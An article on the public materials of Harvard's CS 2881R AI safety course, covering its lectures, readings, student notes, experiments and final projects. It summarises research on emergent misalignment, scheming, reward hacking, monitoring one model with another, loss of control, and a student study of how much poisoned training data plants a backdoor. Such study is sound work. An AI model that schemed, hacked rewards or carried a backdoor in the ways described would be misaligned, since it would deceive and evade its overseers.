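# The public materials of Harvard CS 2881, Boaz Barak's AI safety course

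## The course and how its materials were released

CS 2881R is a Harvard University course on AI safety. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, taught it in fall 2025 and fall 2026 under the official title "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety" (ML stands for machine learning). Barak holds a named chair at Harvard and also works on alignment and safety at OpenAI. Enrollment is limited, but much of what the course produced is open to anyone: schedules and reading lists, lecture videos, slides, and students' notes, experiments and final projects.

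AI safety means preventing or limiting harm from artificial intelligence, whether accidental or deliberate. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, says the British government uses the phrase in about this sense, but that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Alignment is the narrower problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend and in keeping with human values. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that learns to predict text. Fine-tuning trains such a model further, after its main training, on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

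*CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), the course's home page, lists thirteen Thursday lectures for the first year, each two and three-quarter hours long. Students had to attend all of them, do the reading beforehand and discuss it in an online forum, and a group of students was to present an experiment at each lecture. Barak asked for comfort with proofs, probability and information theory, an undergraduate-level grounding in machine learning, and enough Python to train a basic neural network. He encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could, and warned that he would therefore expect more ambitious work than in past years. The teaching fellows, Harvard's term for teaching assistants, were Natalie Abreu, Roy Rinberg, Hanlin Zhang and Sunny Qin.

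### One lecture in 2023, then a call for suggestions

Barak had taught AI safety before, in a single three-hour lecture in his 2023 course on the foundations of deep learning. He wrote up some of it as *Thoughts on AI safety* on Windows On Theory, the blog where he later announced CS 2881R. The risks he listed ranged from self-driving car failures and unfair bail decisions to humanity losing control of its future. For each, he asked whether better AI would reduce or increase the danger. The 2025 course had a whole session on this question, titled "Capabilities vs. Safety".

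He was sceptical then that an AI system would turn into an adversary with aims of its own. He argued that a language model's main training teaches it to imitate humanity as a whole rather than any one person, and that the later training, which rewards it for pleasing people, is a thin layer on top. He cited figures for a model from Anthropic, another AI company, which had about 10¹¹ tokens (pieces of text) in its main training and about 10⁵ human judgements in the later stage. That part of the argument is now dated. By 2025 the reading for his second lecture included the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that owes much of its reasoning ability to reinforcement learning (training by reward).

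The full course first became public on 3 July 2025, when Barak posted *Call for suggestions* on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers read. His wishes for the course, which he called "somewhat conflicting", included covering nearly every way AI could go wrong, as well as policy, forecasting and lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. Yet he intended 80% of the course to be technical, with research papers and hands-on projects, because he gets "antsy" without math and code. He also warned that he had never managed to teach from anyone else's material.

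In the replies, a staff member of Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, wanted a good part of the course to cover scheming, where an AI system pretends to be aligned while it pursues another goal. Another commenter proposed teaching the barriers to a solution, as complexity theory does with proofs that whole classes of technique cannot settle the P versus NP problem. An example in AI safety would be the argument that if people get only one attempt at building a safe superhuman AI, no plan that depends on first watching a superhuman AI in action can work.

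A third suggestion was agent foundations, the mathematical study of, among other things, how a reasoner can trust one more capable than itself. Barak replied that this was close to his own background, since complexity theorists have long studied how a weak party can check the work of a strong one, but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". The commenter responded that every rigorous empirical science also needs theory, and that Barak had not taught cryptography through experiments alone.

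The schedule suggests who had the most influence. Scheming got its own session, with a speaker from Redwood. Another session took much of its reading from the forecaster Tom Davidson, whom a commenter had recommended on the speed of AI progress. Agent foundations got no session. Whether Barak kept to his 80% depends on how one counts. Four of the thirteen sessions, more than a fifth, have titles that point to policy or social effects (content policies, economic impacts, emotional reliance and persuasion, military and surveillance uses), although student experiments restored some of the math and code.

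### The introductory post and Homework Zero

Barak published *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* on Windows On Theory on 20 July 2025, mainly for Harvard and MIT students who were thinking of applying to the course. The two universities let their students register for each other's courses. He begins by saying that there is a significant chance that AI will change the world profoundly within years or decades, and that experts disagree about how large the change will be and whether it will be good.

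To show how widely the forecasts differ, he plots a set of published scenarios for the next decade by their effect on economic output and life expectancy. He had o3, an OpenAI model, turn the scenarios into numbers, which he says are illustrative. An appendix lists nine scenarios. In the utopian one, output grows by 55% over the decade and people live eight years longer. In a plateau, output grows by about 20% and life expectancy rises by one year. In the catastrophe, output falls by 30% and life expectancy by thirty years. The thirty-year figure does not match its own assumption of a three-year loss annually from the fourth year on, which comes to twenty-one years over the decade. The plot is useful for showing how far apart the forecasts are, but not for finer comparisons.

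Barak points out that forecasters can also be too cautious. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for expecting fast progress, had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8%, and AI systems had just done it. Christiano also gave a 15% chance of a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, by 2030. Barak leaves readers to decide how the first forecast bears on the second.

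From there he moves to what a course can do about it. Everyone would like to end up in the corner of the plot with high output and long lives, so the course would concentrate on the technical side of getting there, and above all on staying out of the opposite corner. Two themes would run through it:

- **Measurement.** Once researchers in AI can measure an objective, Barak observes, they can usually improve on it. Safety is harder to measure than most things, because what matters may be the worst case, or the way several people and AI systems interact, or a behaviour such as "cheating" that nobody has defined well.
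- **Scale.** AI systems keep growing in data, computing power, ability and reach. So for every safety problem one should ask whether it gets better or worse with scale, and for every proposed remedy, whether it will work better or worse.

Barak then listed nineteen questions the course might take up. Some are technical, such as whether a model can withstand people who tamper with its inputs, whether making it robust reduces its ability elsewhere, and whether one can always trace bad behaviour back to the training data or objective. Others are closer to philosophy, such as whether the goal of alignment is an AI that follows instructions, one that has good values, or something else. He predicted that the class would not get to many of them.

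Homework Zero, which applicants had to submit to be considered for a place, comes at the end. Barak capped enrolment because he wanted real discussion and because computing power costs money, and he made clear that submitting the homework did not guarantee a place. Applicants had to replicate a variant of emergent misalignment, a result by Betley and colleagues. They had found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Applicants were asked to follow a later version by Turner and colleagues, who had produced the effect in much smaller models. This helps explain how a budget of $40 per applicant, which the course reimbursed, could be enough. Applicants who had filled in an interest form received an invitation to a repository with code and instructions, and the deadline was 11:59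 pm on Monday, 4 August.

This was a well-chosen filter. Students who finished it had fine-tuned a model, tested its behaviour and seen one of the field's more surprising results before the first class.

### What came out in the first year

In a comment on the introductory post, a reader asked Barak to consider recording the class, since few people with his inside experience teach the subject. The first lecture took place on 4 September 2025. On 10 September, in a short post titled *CS 2881*, Barak pointed readers of Windows On Theory to the course website, which now had the lecture's video and slides. Homework Zero, which had gone out by invitation in July, was also publicly available there.

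In the same post, Barak said that future posts about the course would appear on LessWrong "since many people interested in AI safety visit that." By 11 September the forum had a tag for the course, which collects posts about it on one page. LessWrong's *CS 2881r* (2025) dates the first lecture notes and the first report of a student experiment to 14 September, and Barak's own reflections, "Learnings from AI safety course so far", to 27 September. By 24 November the page held fifteen posts, including the call for suggestions and a link to the introductory post. Barak had posted three of the fifteen and students the rest. He later said in the suggestions thread that all the lectures were on YouTube.

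The later materials were a page of final projects, a report on the course evaluation, and a post by the head teaching fellow. In 2026 Barak used the website for the new class and archived the fall 2025 version, so the first year's schedule and readings remain available.

### The second year

The home page Barak put up for fall 2026 again asked applicants for a Homework Zero, due on 5 August, and described it as "necessary but not sufficient" for a place. Attendance stayed mandatory. Registered students had access to Canvas, Harvard's course management system, and Perusall, a tool for commenting on readings together, so part of the course's discussion is not public. The biggest change was in the preparation, which in 2025 had been a survey of other people's forecasts and a plan for studying safety. The 2026 page instead assigned two posts from Windows On Theory, the longer of which is a political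 argument by Barak.

He published it, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), on 13 July 2026. Suppose, he writes, that the arrival of artificial general intelligence has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. What happened? He sorts the answers into five overlapping families. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI systems might escape human control. A few people might take power, or the balance between countries might tip towards authoritarian states. The fifth family is the "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up to a disaster with no single cause, and this is Barak's own guess if things do go badly. (In 2023 he had borrowed the same phrase for something else, the idea that a superhuman AI might have no single goal.)

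His main claim is that a remedy for one of these scenarios can make another worse. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but it also gives them an advantage over everyone else. Barak calls this the choice between control and distribution. He rejects both extremes but leans towards distribution, because he thinks a future controlled by AI or a small unelected group would be bad even if everyone in it were comfortable. He therefore wants safety restrictions to be narrow and to address specific, measurable risks.

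In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between adding features and fixing bugs, and a hospital that could never pay for round-the-clock security staff could use AI agents instead. He is less sure about biological weapons, because many people may already be able to get the materials, and lack of knowledge may be the main obstacle. Openly available models keep improving, so he sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to delay the threat. He thinks governments should use that time to work on early detection of viruses, rapid vaccines and the screening of DNA orders.

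Barak's argument about loss of control depends largely on an idea he calls "bounded misalignment". A model given a task X may cheat at X, or pursue X so eagerly that it breaks rules any sensible person would keep. But Barak thinks current models do not, by and large, pretend to do X while secretly working towards an unrelated goal Z. If he is right, one model can monitor another without the two colluding, and more monitoring improves the chance of catching a failure. Extra monitors would add nothing if the models shared a hidden goal. Barak concedes that scheming may still emerge as models improve, and that tests for it are difficult and will get harder. This weakens his argument, because his main evidence is that very capable models do not seem to scheme, and that evidence can be no more reliable than the tests.

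Barak adds a simple mathematical model of AI systems that help to build their successors. He treats the succession as one continuous process, Agent(t), whose misalignment m(t) follows a differential equation. He finds it hard to believe that dm/dt will be exactly zero, so he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, and he is optimistic that with enough investment it will shrink. This seems too quick, because misalignment could also level off. If new misalignment enters at a steady rate a, while training removes a fixed proportion b of what is present, then dm/dt = a − bm. In that case m settles at a/b from any starting point, without any fine balance between a and b, and the important question is whether people can live with that level.

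Barak relies much more on oversight than on the good character of AI systems to guard against concentrated power. A model working in a classified setting has too little information about the outside world to recognise a power grab, and even if it could, he would not want it to be free to leak secrets. He wants models to have the character of a neighbour who helps carry the groceries, not that of a Gandhi or a Churchill. But a model could make an excellent watchdog. People could show it more secret material than they would show any human inspector, because they can erase its memory afterwards, and no one can hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. This only works if the bodies that oversee government have strong models of their own, and Barak wants the press and ordinary citizens to have them too.

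The other post set as preparation, "All Watched Over", takes its title from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about people living under the care of "machines of loving grace". Barak (2026) had been rereading *Hackers*, Steven Levy's history of early computer enthusiasts, with his daughter. He recalls how the poem inspired the Californian hardware hackers of the 1970s and Community Memory, an early computerized public bulletin board, then turns to the image the same words call up in 2026. "Machines of Loving Grace" is also the title of an optimistic essay about AI by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Barak opens the other preparatory post with Amodei's hopes for medicine and long life, then asks what could go wrong.

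Two students from the first year came back as teaching fellows in 2026. Natalia Siwek had co-written the notes on the opening lecture, which LessWrong lists under her username, and Ege Çakar had written those on the third, about attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The new class's notes, now called "scribe notes", appeared on Windows On Theory instead of LessWrong. By late November 2026, Barak's page there listed notes for the first six lectures, the sixth of which was on 8 October. The writers introduce themselves at the top of the notes. Several are second- or third-year undergraduates, although this is a graduate course.

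## The lectures: videos, slides, readings and notes

### What an outsider finds for one lecture

Outside readers can start from Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), an index page with links to the YouTube playlist, the lecture notes and the students' projects. The sixth lecture of 2025, on recursive self-improvement (roughly, AI that speeds up AI research), illustrates how the parts fit together. The course website lists four works to read beforehand and nine optional ones, including an interactive simulator, and the video is on YouTube. Four days after the lecture, three students posted notes on LessWrong with links to the video and slides. They summarised the argument, reported the experiment that another group had presented in class, and finished with their own doubts about the readings.

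The notes vary a lot in length. LessWrong estimates that the notes on recursive self-improvement take six minutes to read and Çakar's notes on security take twenty-six. It makes sense to follow the lectures in order, because Barak said in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he wanted each one to build on what students had already seen rather than be a guest's "canned talk".

Some of what happened in class is missing from the public materials. A fixed camera recorded the lectures automatically, and Barak warned that it might not pick up the whiteboard or the discussion. He also promised to respect the wishes of outside speakers who did not want to be recorded. His schedule does not mark any talk as withheld, and he later said that all the lectures were on YouTube, so perhaps few speakers refused, or none. The students' discussion of the readings is harder to find because some of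 it, at least in 2026, was on Canvas and Perusall.

The 2025 schedule is also partly a plan rather than a full record of what took place. For several weeks, the experiment is still "to be determined". The session on emotional reliance and persuasion lists subtopics about regulation, standards and audits, which look like leftovers from a different lecture. Barak named Joel Becker of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, as a confirmed guest, but the schedule has no session under Becker's name.

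### The two schedules

The table gives the 2025 schedule beside the 2026 sessions. A question mark means a detail is unconfirmed. The 2025 column omits videos because Barak said every lecture had one.

| Week | Fall 2025: topic and guests | Also public | Fall 2026: topic and guests | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 Sept: Introduction | Slides, notes, experiment report | Date ?: Introduction | Video, notes |
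| 2 | 11 Sept: Modern LLM training | Reading list, notes, experiment report | 10 Sept: Cyber capabilities (Nicholas Carlini) | Notes; video ? |
| 3 | 18 Sept: Adversarial robustness and security (Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, Anthropic) | Notes | 17 Sept: Modern LLM training and inference | Video, slides, notes |
| 4 | 25 Sept: Model specifications and compliance | ? | 24 Sept: Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories (Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo) | Notes; video ? |
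| 5 | 2 Oct: Content policies (Ziad Reslan, OpenAI) | Notes | 1 Oct: Economics of AI (Erik Brynjolfsson, Chad Jones) | Video, slides, notes, experiment code |
| 6 | 9 Oct: Recursive self-improvement | Reading list, slides, notes | 8 Oct: Grading, reward hacking and alignment (John Schulman) | Notes; video ? |
| 7 | 16 Oct: Capabilities vs. safety | ? | ? | ? |
| 8 | 23 Oct: Scheming, reward hacking and deception (Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research; Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research) | Reading list | 22 Oct: Open language models (Nathan Lambert) | Slides |
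| 9 | 30 Oct: Economic impacts (Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI) | ? | ? | ? |
| 10 | 6 Nov: Interpretability (Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind; Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, OpenAI; Jack Lindsey, Anthropic; all remote) | ? | ? | ? |
| 11 | 13 Nov: Emotional reliance and persuasion | ? | ? | ? |
| 12 | 20 Nov: Military and surveillance uses | ? | ? | ? |
| 13 | 4 Dec: AI 2035, with student projects | Video of project talks | ? | ? |

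LLM stands for large language model. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Reward hacking means scoring well on whatever the training rewards without doing what the trainers wanted.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 syllabus also has sessions on biosecurity and on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account. Neither topic had its own session in 2025. The dates and speakers for both are unconfirmed.

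Carlini, a security researcher, returned in 2026. In 2025 he and Warr had covered attacks on AI systems and how to defend against them. His 2026 session, "Cyber capabilities", seems from its title to be about what AI systems can do in computer security. Economics moved from the ninth week to the fifth, with two academic economists in place of OpenAI's chief economist. One of them, Jones, co-wrote "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", which had been optional reading for the 2025 lecture on recursive self-improvement. In 2026 the economics session came a week after the lecture on that topic.

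*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) covers open models, which had no session of their own in the first year. Lambert defines an open-weight model as one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download and run. For an open-source model, the developer must also release the training data and code, so that others can study or reproduce it. By these definitions, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source. NVIDIA's Nemotron falls between the two because NVIDIA publishes much of the training data but not all of it.

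This matters for safety because open weights let outsiders run and modify a model but don't show them what its makers trained it on. Lambert starts by asking who should control the technology, and also asks whether open platforms can be controlled at all. His timeline of important open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. From January 2025 to August 2026, every model on it is Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss. The lecture is directly relevant to Barak's choice between control and distribution, because if an American company or government restricts its own strongest models, people can still download capable models from elsewhere.

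### The introduction and model training

In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, the first set of notes, Chooi, Siwek and Wang introduce themselves as two Harvard undergraduates and one from MIT, and explain why they took the class. Later groups copied this personal opening. Chooi helps run Harvard's AI safety student group and hoped to learn about dangers he might have overlooked. He also points readers to two of Barak's essays, "Machines of Faithful Obedience" and "Six Thoughts on AI Safety". Siwek wanted a more academic grounding in the subject. It helps to know who wrote each set of notes, because the writers were learning the material that week. The lecture's experiment continued the work on emergent misalignment from Homework Zero.

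In the second week, Barak covered how companies make language models. The five required readings show how the later stages of training developed between 2022 and 2025, and most of what he taught afterward about safety depends on them.

The first, by Ouyang and colleagues, describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A is ahead by one point, it is about 73%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where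 it started. The reward model only approximates what people want, so without the penalty, training can produce answers that the reward model overrates.

In "Constitutional AI", Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some human judgements with AI ones. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and a model then also compares answers to judge which is less harmful. This is much cheaper than paying people, but the result depends on how well a model interprets the principles.

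The two DeepSeek papers deal with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. DeepSeekMath, by Shao and colleagues, introduced a method in which the model tries the same problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt scores +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, and training makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so useful problems are ones that the model sometimes but not always solves. DeepSeek-R1 applied this method on a large scale to train a model that reasons at length before it answers.

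In the fifth paper, "Deliberative Alignment", Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (including Barak) use such reasoning for safety. They train a model on the text of its safety rules and teach it to reason about which rules apply before it replies.

Reading the papers in this order raises the question of what the training rewards, which recurs throughout the rest of the course. It may reward human approval, a model's reading of some principles, or a correct final answer, and each of these leaves a different gap between what the trainers measure and what they want. In 2026 Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, gave a lecture on grading and reward hacking.

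Barak taught the training lecture himself again in 2026, a week later in the term, and added inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. Daniel Schwartz, Dev Desai and Ed Gerrard wrote the notes, which Barak (2026) published with the video and slides.

### Recursive self-improvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Qin, Khan and Liu (2025), in *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, use it more loosely, for the feedback that begins once models help design other models, generate their training data or automate research. By that definition it has already started, and the dispute is over the feedback's strength.

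To make the question precise, they define a measure of intelligence, I(t). It is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at time t, where length means how long a person would need, with the success rate, cost and running time all fixed (for example, 50% success for $100 within an hour). They then set out three ways in which I could grow:

- **Linear growth.** Each period adds the same amount, so I(t + 1) = I(t) + c.
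- **Exponential growth.** Each period multiplies intelligence by the same factor, so I(t + 1) = c·I(t), with c greater than 1.
- **Growth to a vertical asymptote.** Each multiplication takes less time than the last, in inverse proportion to I. The solution is I(t) = K/(t* − t), where K is a constant, and it becomes infinite at the date t*.

They find the third most concerning. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six, the one after that three, and so on. All the doublings fit within twenty-four months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula has to fail before t*, but a great deal could happen before it does.

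Qin and colleagues next ask what would produce each kind of growth. They assume that progress depends on current intelligence I and computing power C, with dI/dt ∝ Iᵅ·C¹⁻ᵅ, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Smarter systems also help increase the supply of computing power, at a rate dC/dt ∝ Iᶜ. If the exponent c is below 1, growth is polynomial and self-improvement "fizzles". If c is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, intelligence goes to infinity in finite time.

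The mathematics is right, but "fizzles" is misleading for the first case. With α and c both equal to one half, intelligence grows as t⁶, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies intelligence by 64. The dividing line at c = 1 also depends on the two exponents in the first equation adding up to exactly 1. If research had diminishing returns, with exponents of, say, 0.3 and 0.5, an explosion would require c above 1.4.

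A larger problem is that the model rules out by assumption an explosion that comes from better software alone. If computing power stays fixed, the first equation reduces to dI/dt ∝ Iᵅ, which cannot explode when α is below 1. Yet the possibility of a software-only explosion is one of the main points in dispute. In one of the required readings, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish a software explosion from those that also need better chips or more chip factories, and two of the optional readings are entirely about whether it could happen. Barak put sceptics on the list too. Julian Schrittwieser appears twice, with "The Case Against the Singularity" from 2020 and a 2025 post titled "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again".

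The notes also include a calculation of how fast AI takes over existing work. Suppose the share of tasks too complex for an AI of intelligence I is about I⁻ᵏ. If I grows exponentially at rate g, that share shrinks as e^(−kgt), falling by the same proportion every month without ever reaching zero. Qin and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. No one knows k, but if it were 1, the share of tasks still left to people would also halve every seven months, and if it were one half, every fourteen.

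What remains may be expensive, which the students explain with the economist William Baumol's idea of cost disease. In their example, a farmer and a teacher each earn a dollar a day, the farmer by producing six meals and the teacher by teaching four students. Then farming becomes five times as productive. Teachers' pay has to keep up with farmers', or no one would teach, but a teacher still has only four students. The price of a day's teaching for one student therefore rises from one and a half meals to seven and a half.

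Qin and colleagues suggest that recursive self-improvement would cure the disease, because AI could also do the teaching. That may eventually be true, but until then the same effect could slow AI research itself. If half of a research project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments to run, an AI that writes code instantly can only double the project's speed.

For dates and numbers, the students relied on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters. *AI 2027* treats progress as a combination of more computing power and better algorithms, and estimates that AI assistance speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026. It forecasts a superhuman coder by March 2027 and, by September 2027, an AI researcher better than any human. That researcher would make algorithmic progress about fifty times as fast, so a year's progress would take about a week. The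 speedup would be even larger without shortages of computing power.

The students point out that each of these forecasts rests on several uncertain assumptions, and that the errors multiply. Data centres could become much more expensive, experiments might be impossible to run in parallel, or governments could step in. They conclude that AI might merely continue the current exponential trend, give a boost that wears off, or set off an explosion. This conclusion is better supported and much more cautious than their opening, where they call recursive self-improvement "an emergent property of scaling laws" rather than speculation.

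Anyone quoting from the notes should check the originals. Qin and colleagues credit "Takeoff Speeds" to Anthropic, but it is a talk Davidson gave there. They also attribute a quotation to I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, that does not match the passage Salvaggio (2026) quotes from him in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

In 2026 the subject moved up to the fourth week and had two guests, Kokotajlo and Patel. Kokotajlo is a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario the first class had read. Patel interviews AI researchers at length on his podcast. Six students wrote the notes, twice as many as the year before.

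Six weeks after that lecture, METR estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company had made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though "with substantial uncertainty". On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have made only 1.2 years' worth of progress without AI, so AI sped up progress by about 70%. That is more than the 50% in *AI 2027*, but the two figures measure different things, since benchmark scores also improve when a company uses more computing power. Salvaggio objects that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly.

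Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) nevertheless reports that the *AI 2027* forecasters, who had pushed their dates back during 2025, now think a superhuman AI researcher will most likely arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's finding. Their individual estimates of when AI will beat the top human experts range from September 2027 to September 2028.

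## Student experiments and final projects

### The weekly experiment

Barak posted a question and a rough method for each experiment on the course website, usually in a sentence or two. For the session on scheming, he asked for a demonstration of how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. Several student groups later wrote up their results on LessWrong.

LessWrong's *CS 2881r* page has reports on at least five of the 2025 experiments. The first report came out ten days after its lecture, and the second almost three weeks after its own. The format continued in 2026, and Windows on Theory (2026) lists experiment code for that year's economics lecture.

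### Whether good behaviour spreads too

For the first experiment, Barak suggested fine-tuning a model on the outputs of another model with a "good persona", then testing it on unrelated material. This is the reverse of the emergent misalignment experiment in Homework Zero, which trained a model on bad examples.

Valerio Pepe's *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed that plan closely. Pepe trained a model on bioethics and tested it on environmental policy, because the two are different enough that learning one shouldn't trivially help with the other. Pepe used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write 50 bioethics questions and vary details such as ages and treatments to make 6,000. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, with instructions to follow the four principles of bioethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice). Pepe then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small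 Meta model from Homework Zero, on these pairs, after an earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed.

The fine-tuned model answered 50 questions on environmental policy, and GPT-4o scored the answers out of 100 for alignment and coherence. Alignment averaged 82.4, compared with 77.6 for the original model, and coherence rose from 81.8 to 84.9.

I would be cautious about calling this "emergent alignment", as Pepe does.

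GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and marked the test, so the fine-tuned model may only have picked up a style that GPT-4o scores highly. Pepe considers this and responds with an example. When asked whether to enforce fishing quotas that deprive communities of their livelihoods, the original model listed pros and cons, with one point on both lists, while the fine-tuned model gave an opinion. GPT-4o scored the answers 75 and 85 for alignment, respectively. The second answer is better, but mainly because it addresses the question, which is not what most people mean by alignment. The confidence intervals are also too narrow. Pepe had GPT-4o repeat each judgement ten times, which mostly measures how consistently GPT-4o marks, not how much the result would change with new questions or another training run.

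Pepe's next test makes the cause less clear. Pepe took 6,000 ordinary requests from Tülu 3, a public training set, and trained one copy of Llama on answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another on Llama's own answers. Both copies were tested on the questions from the original misalignment study. The copy trained on the other models' answers became less coherent, beginning one reply about diabetes with "Oxymoron alert!", and its alignment hardly changed. The copy trained on Llama's own answers improved in both alignment and coherence.

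When Pepe mixed the two kinds of answer, both scores rose roughly in line with the share that Llama had written. So a small model can score higher after extra training that has nothing to do with ethics, and this may explain some of the bioethics gain. A useful control would be to train on GPT-4o's answers to questions with no ethical content and then test on environmental policy. Pepe says that the model was small and the training short, and corrects some figures from the lecture slides, so the written report is a more reliable source for the numbers than the video.

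Later research has concentrated on how bad behaviour generalises. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment under many conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. If that also holds for good behaviour, Pepe's result is less surprising. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the 29 training schedules tested let a model learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned overall.

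*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues, after a manual check of answers, that the usual AI marking overestimates the effect because it counts responses that are not really "emergent". Pepe used the same kind of marking.

### The search for the best name

Barak's second experiment was a search for the best prompt of the form "You are X", where X is one of 10,000 notable people. Each name i has a score P[i], and the probability of choosing it is

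p[i] = exp(P[i]) / Σⱼ exp(P[j]),

where the sum runs over all the names. A policy-gradient method draws a name, gives the model a question under that prompt, and adjusts the scores according to the reward r. In the simplest version, the score of the name drawn changes by η(r − b)(1 − p[i]), and every other score changes by −η(r − b)p[j]. Here η sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline such as the average recent reward.

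Suppose there are three names, each with a score of 0, and η = 1 and b = 0.5. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The search first draws Turing and the model answers correctly, then it draws Beyoncé and the model answers incorrectly.

| | Turing | Curie | Beyoncé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After a right answer as Turing | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| After a wrong answer as Beyoncé | 52.9% | 29.3% | 17.8% |

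When Beyoncé fails, Curie's probability of being chosen rises even though Curie hasn't been tried. With 10,000 names, each would start at 0.01%, so the search would need 10,000 questions to try each name once on average.

The students, Anastasia Ahani and Atticus Wang, made the problem much smaller. *Optimizing Prompts with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their three experiments with small pools of prompts and a different algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB keeps an average reward for each prompt and adds a bonus for prompts it has rarely tried. It then picks the prompt with the highest total, so it returns to prompts that have done well but still tries others.

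The students started with school mathematics problems and prompts telling the model to answer as a famous person. The model solved the problems whichever person it was told to imitate. The Turing prompt still often earned the highest reward, because the reward also favoured a precise, mathematical style.

Next, they told GPT-4o that it knew only what its character knew, and asked it about music theory, tennis and physics. GPT-4o imitated how the characters talk but didn't limit itself to what they would know, so as Einstein it could answer most of the questions in all three subjects. Mozart became the least likely choice for music because GPT-4o padded his answers with personal history and old-fashioned speech, which the reward penalised.

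In the third experiment, the students used true-or-false questions about common misconceptions and about which answers people prefer, with models of three sizes. The winners included Einstein, Buddha and Genghis Khan, but these names mean little because the reward did not seem to rise during the search and the best prompts ended up with nearly equal values. The students attribute this to noise from drawing a different random question each time, which is plausible. If one prompt gives 70% right answers and another 72%, it takes about 8,000 random questions for each to tell them apart reliably. Asking every prompt the same questions would remove much of this noise. More encouragingly, the best character descriptions (such as "a first-principles thinker") did improve scores on held-out questions about misconceptions.

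### The nineteen final projects

Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) has abstracts for nineteen projects from the first year. Several, like the first experiment, look at how fine-tuning can change more about a model than its trainers intended. One group studied how one model's preference for owls can pass to another through lists of numbers the first model wrote. Another found that a model trained to sound angry in chats could also sound angry in other formats, such as stories and blogs.

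The other projects cover a wide range of topics. One tested a method for identifying which of seven language models had written a text. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Another compared how models negotiate and respond to trolley problems. The longer write-ups include a "theory of change", a short account of how the research might reduce harm.

### How much bad data creates a backdoor

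A backdoor is a phrase that triggers behaviour a model does not otherwise show. Anthropic points out that anyone might plant one by posting text online that ends up in a model's training data. One student project used a method from pharmacology to study how much bad data this takes. The students fine-tuned 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 16 poisoning rates, about eleven copies per rate. They estimated that the dose producing half the full effect was 3.60% of the training data, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.33% to 3.82%.

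The repeated runs are the best part of the design. Near the threshold, the same training data produced a backdoor in some runs and not in others, so one run without a backdoor at that dose would be poor evidence that a dataset is safe.

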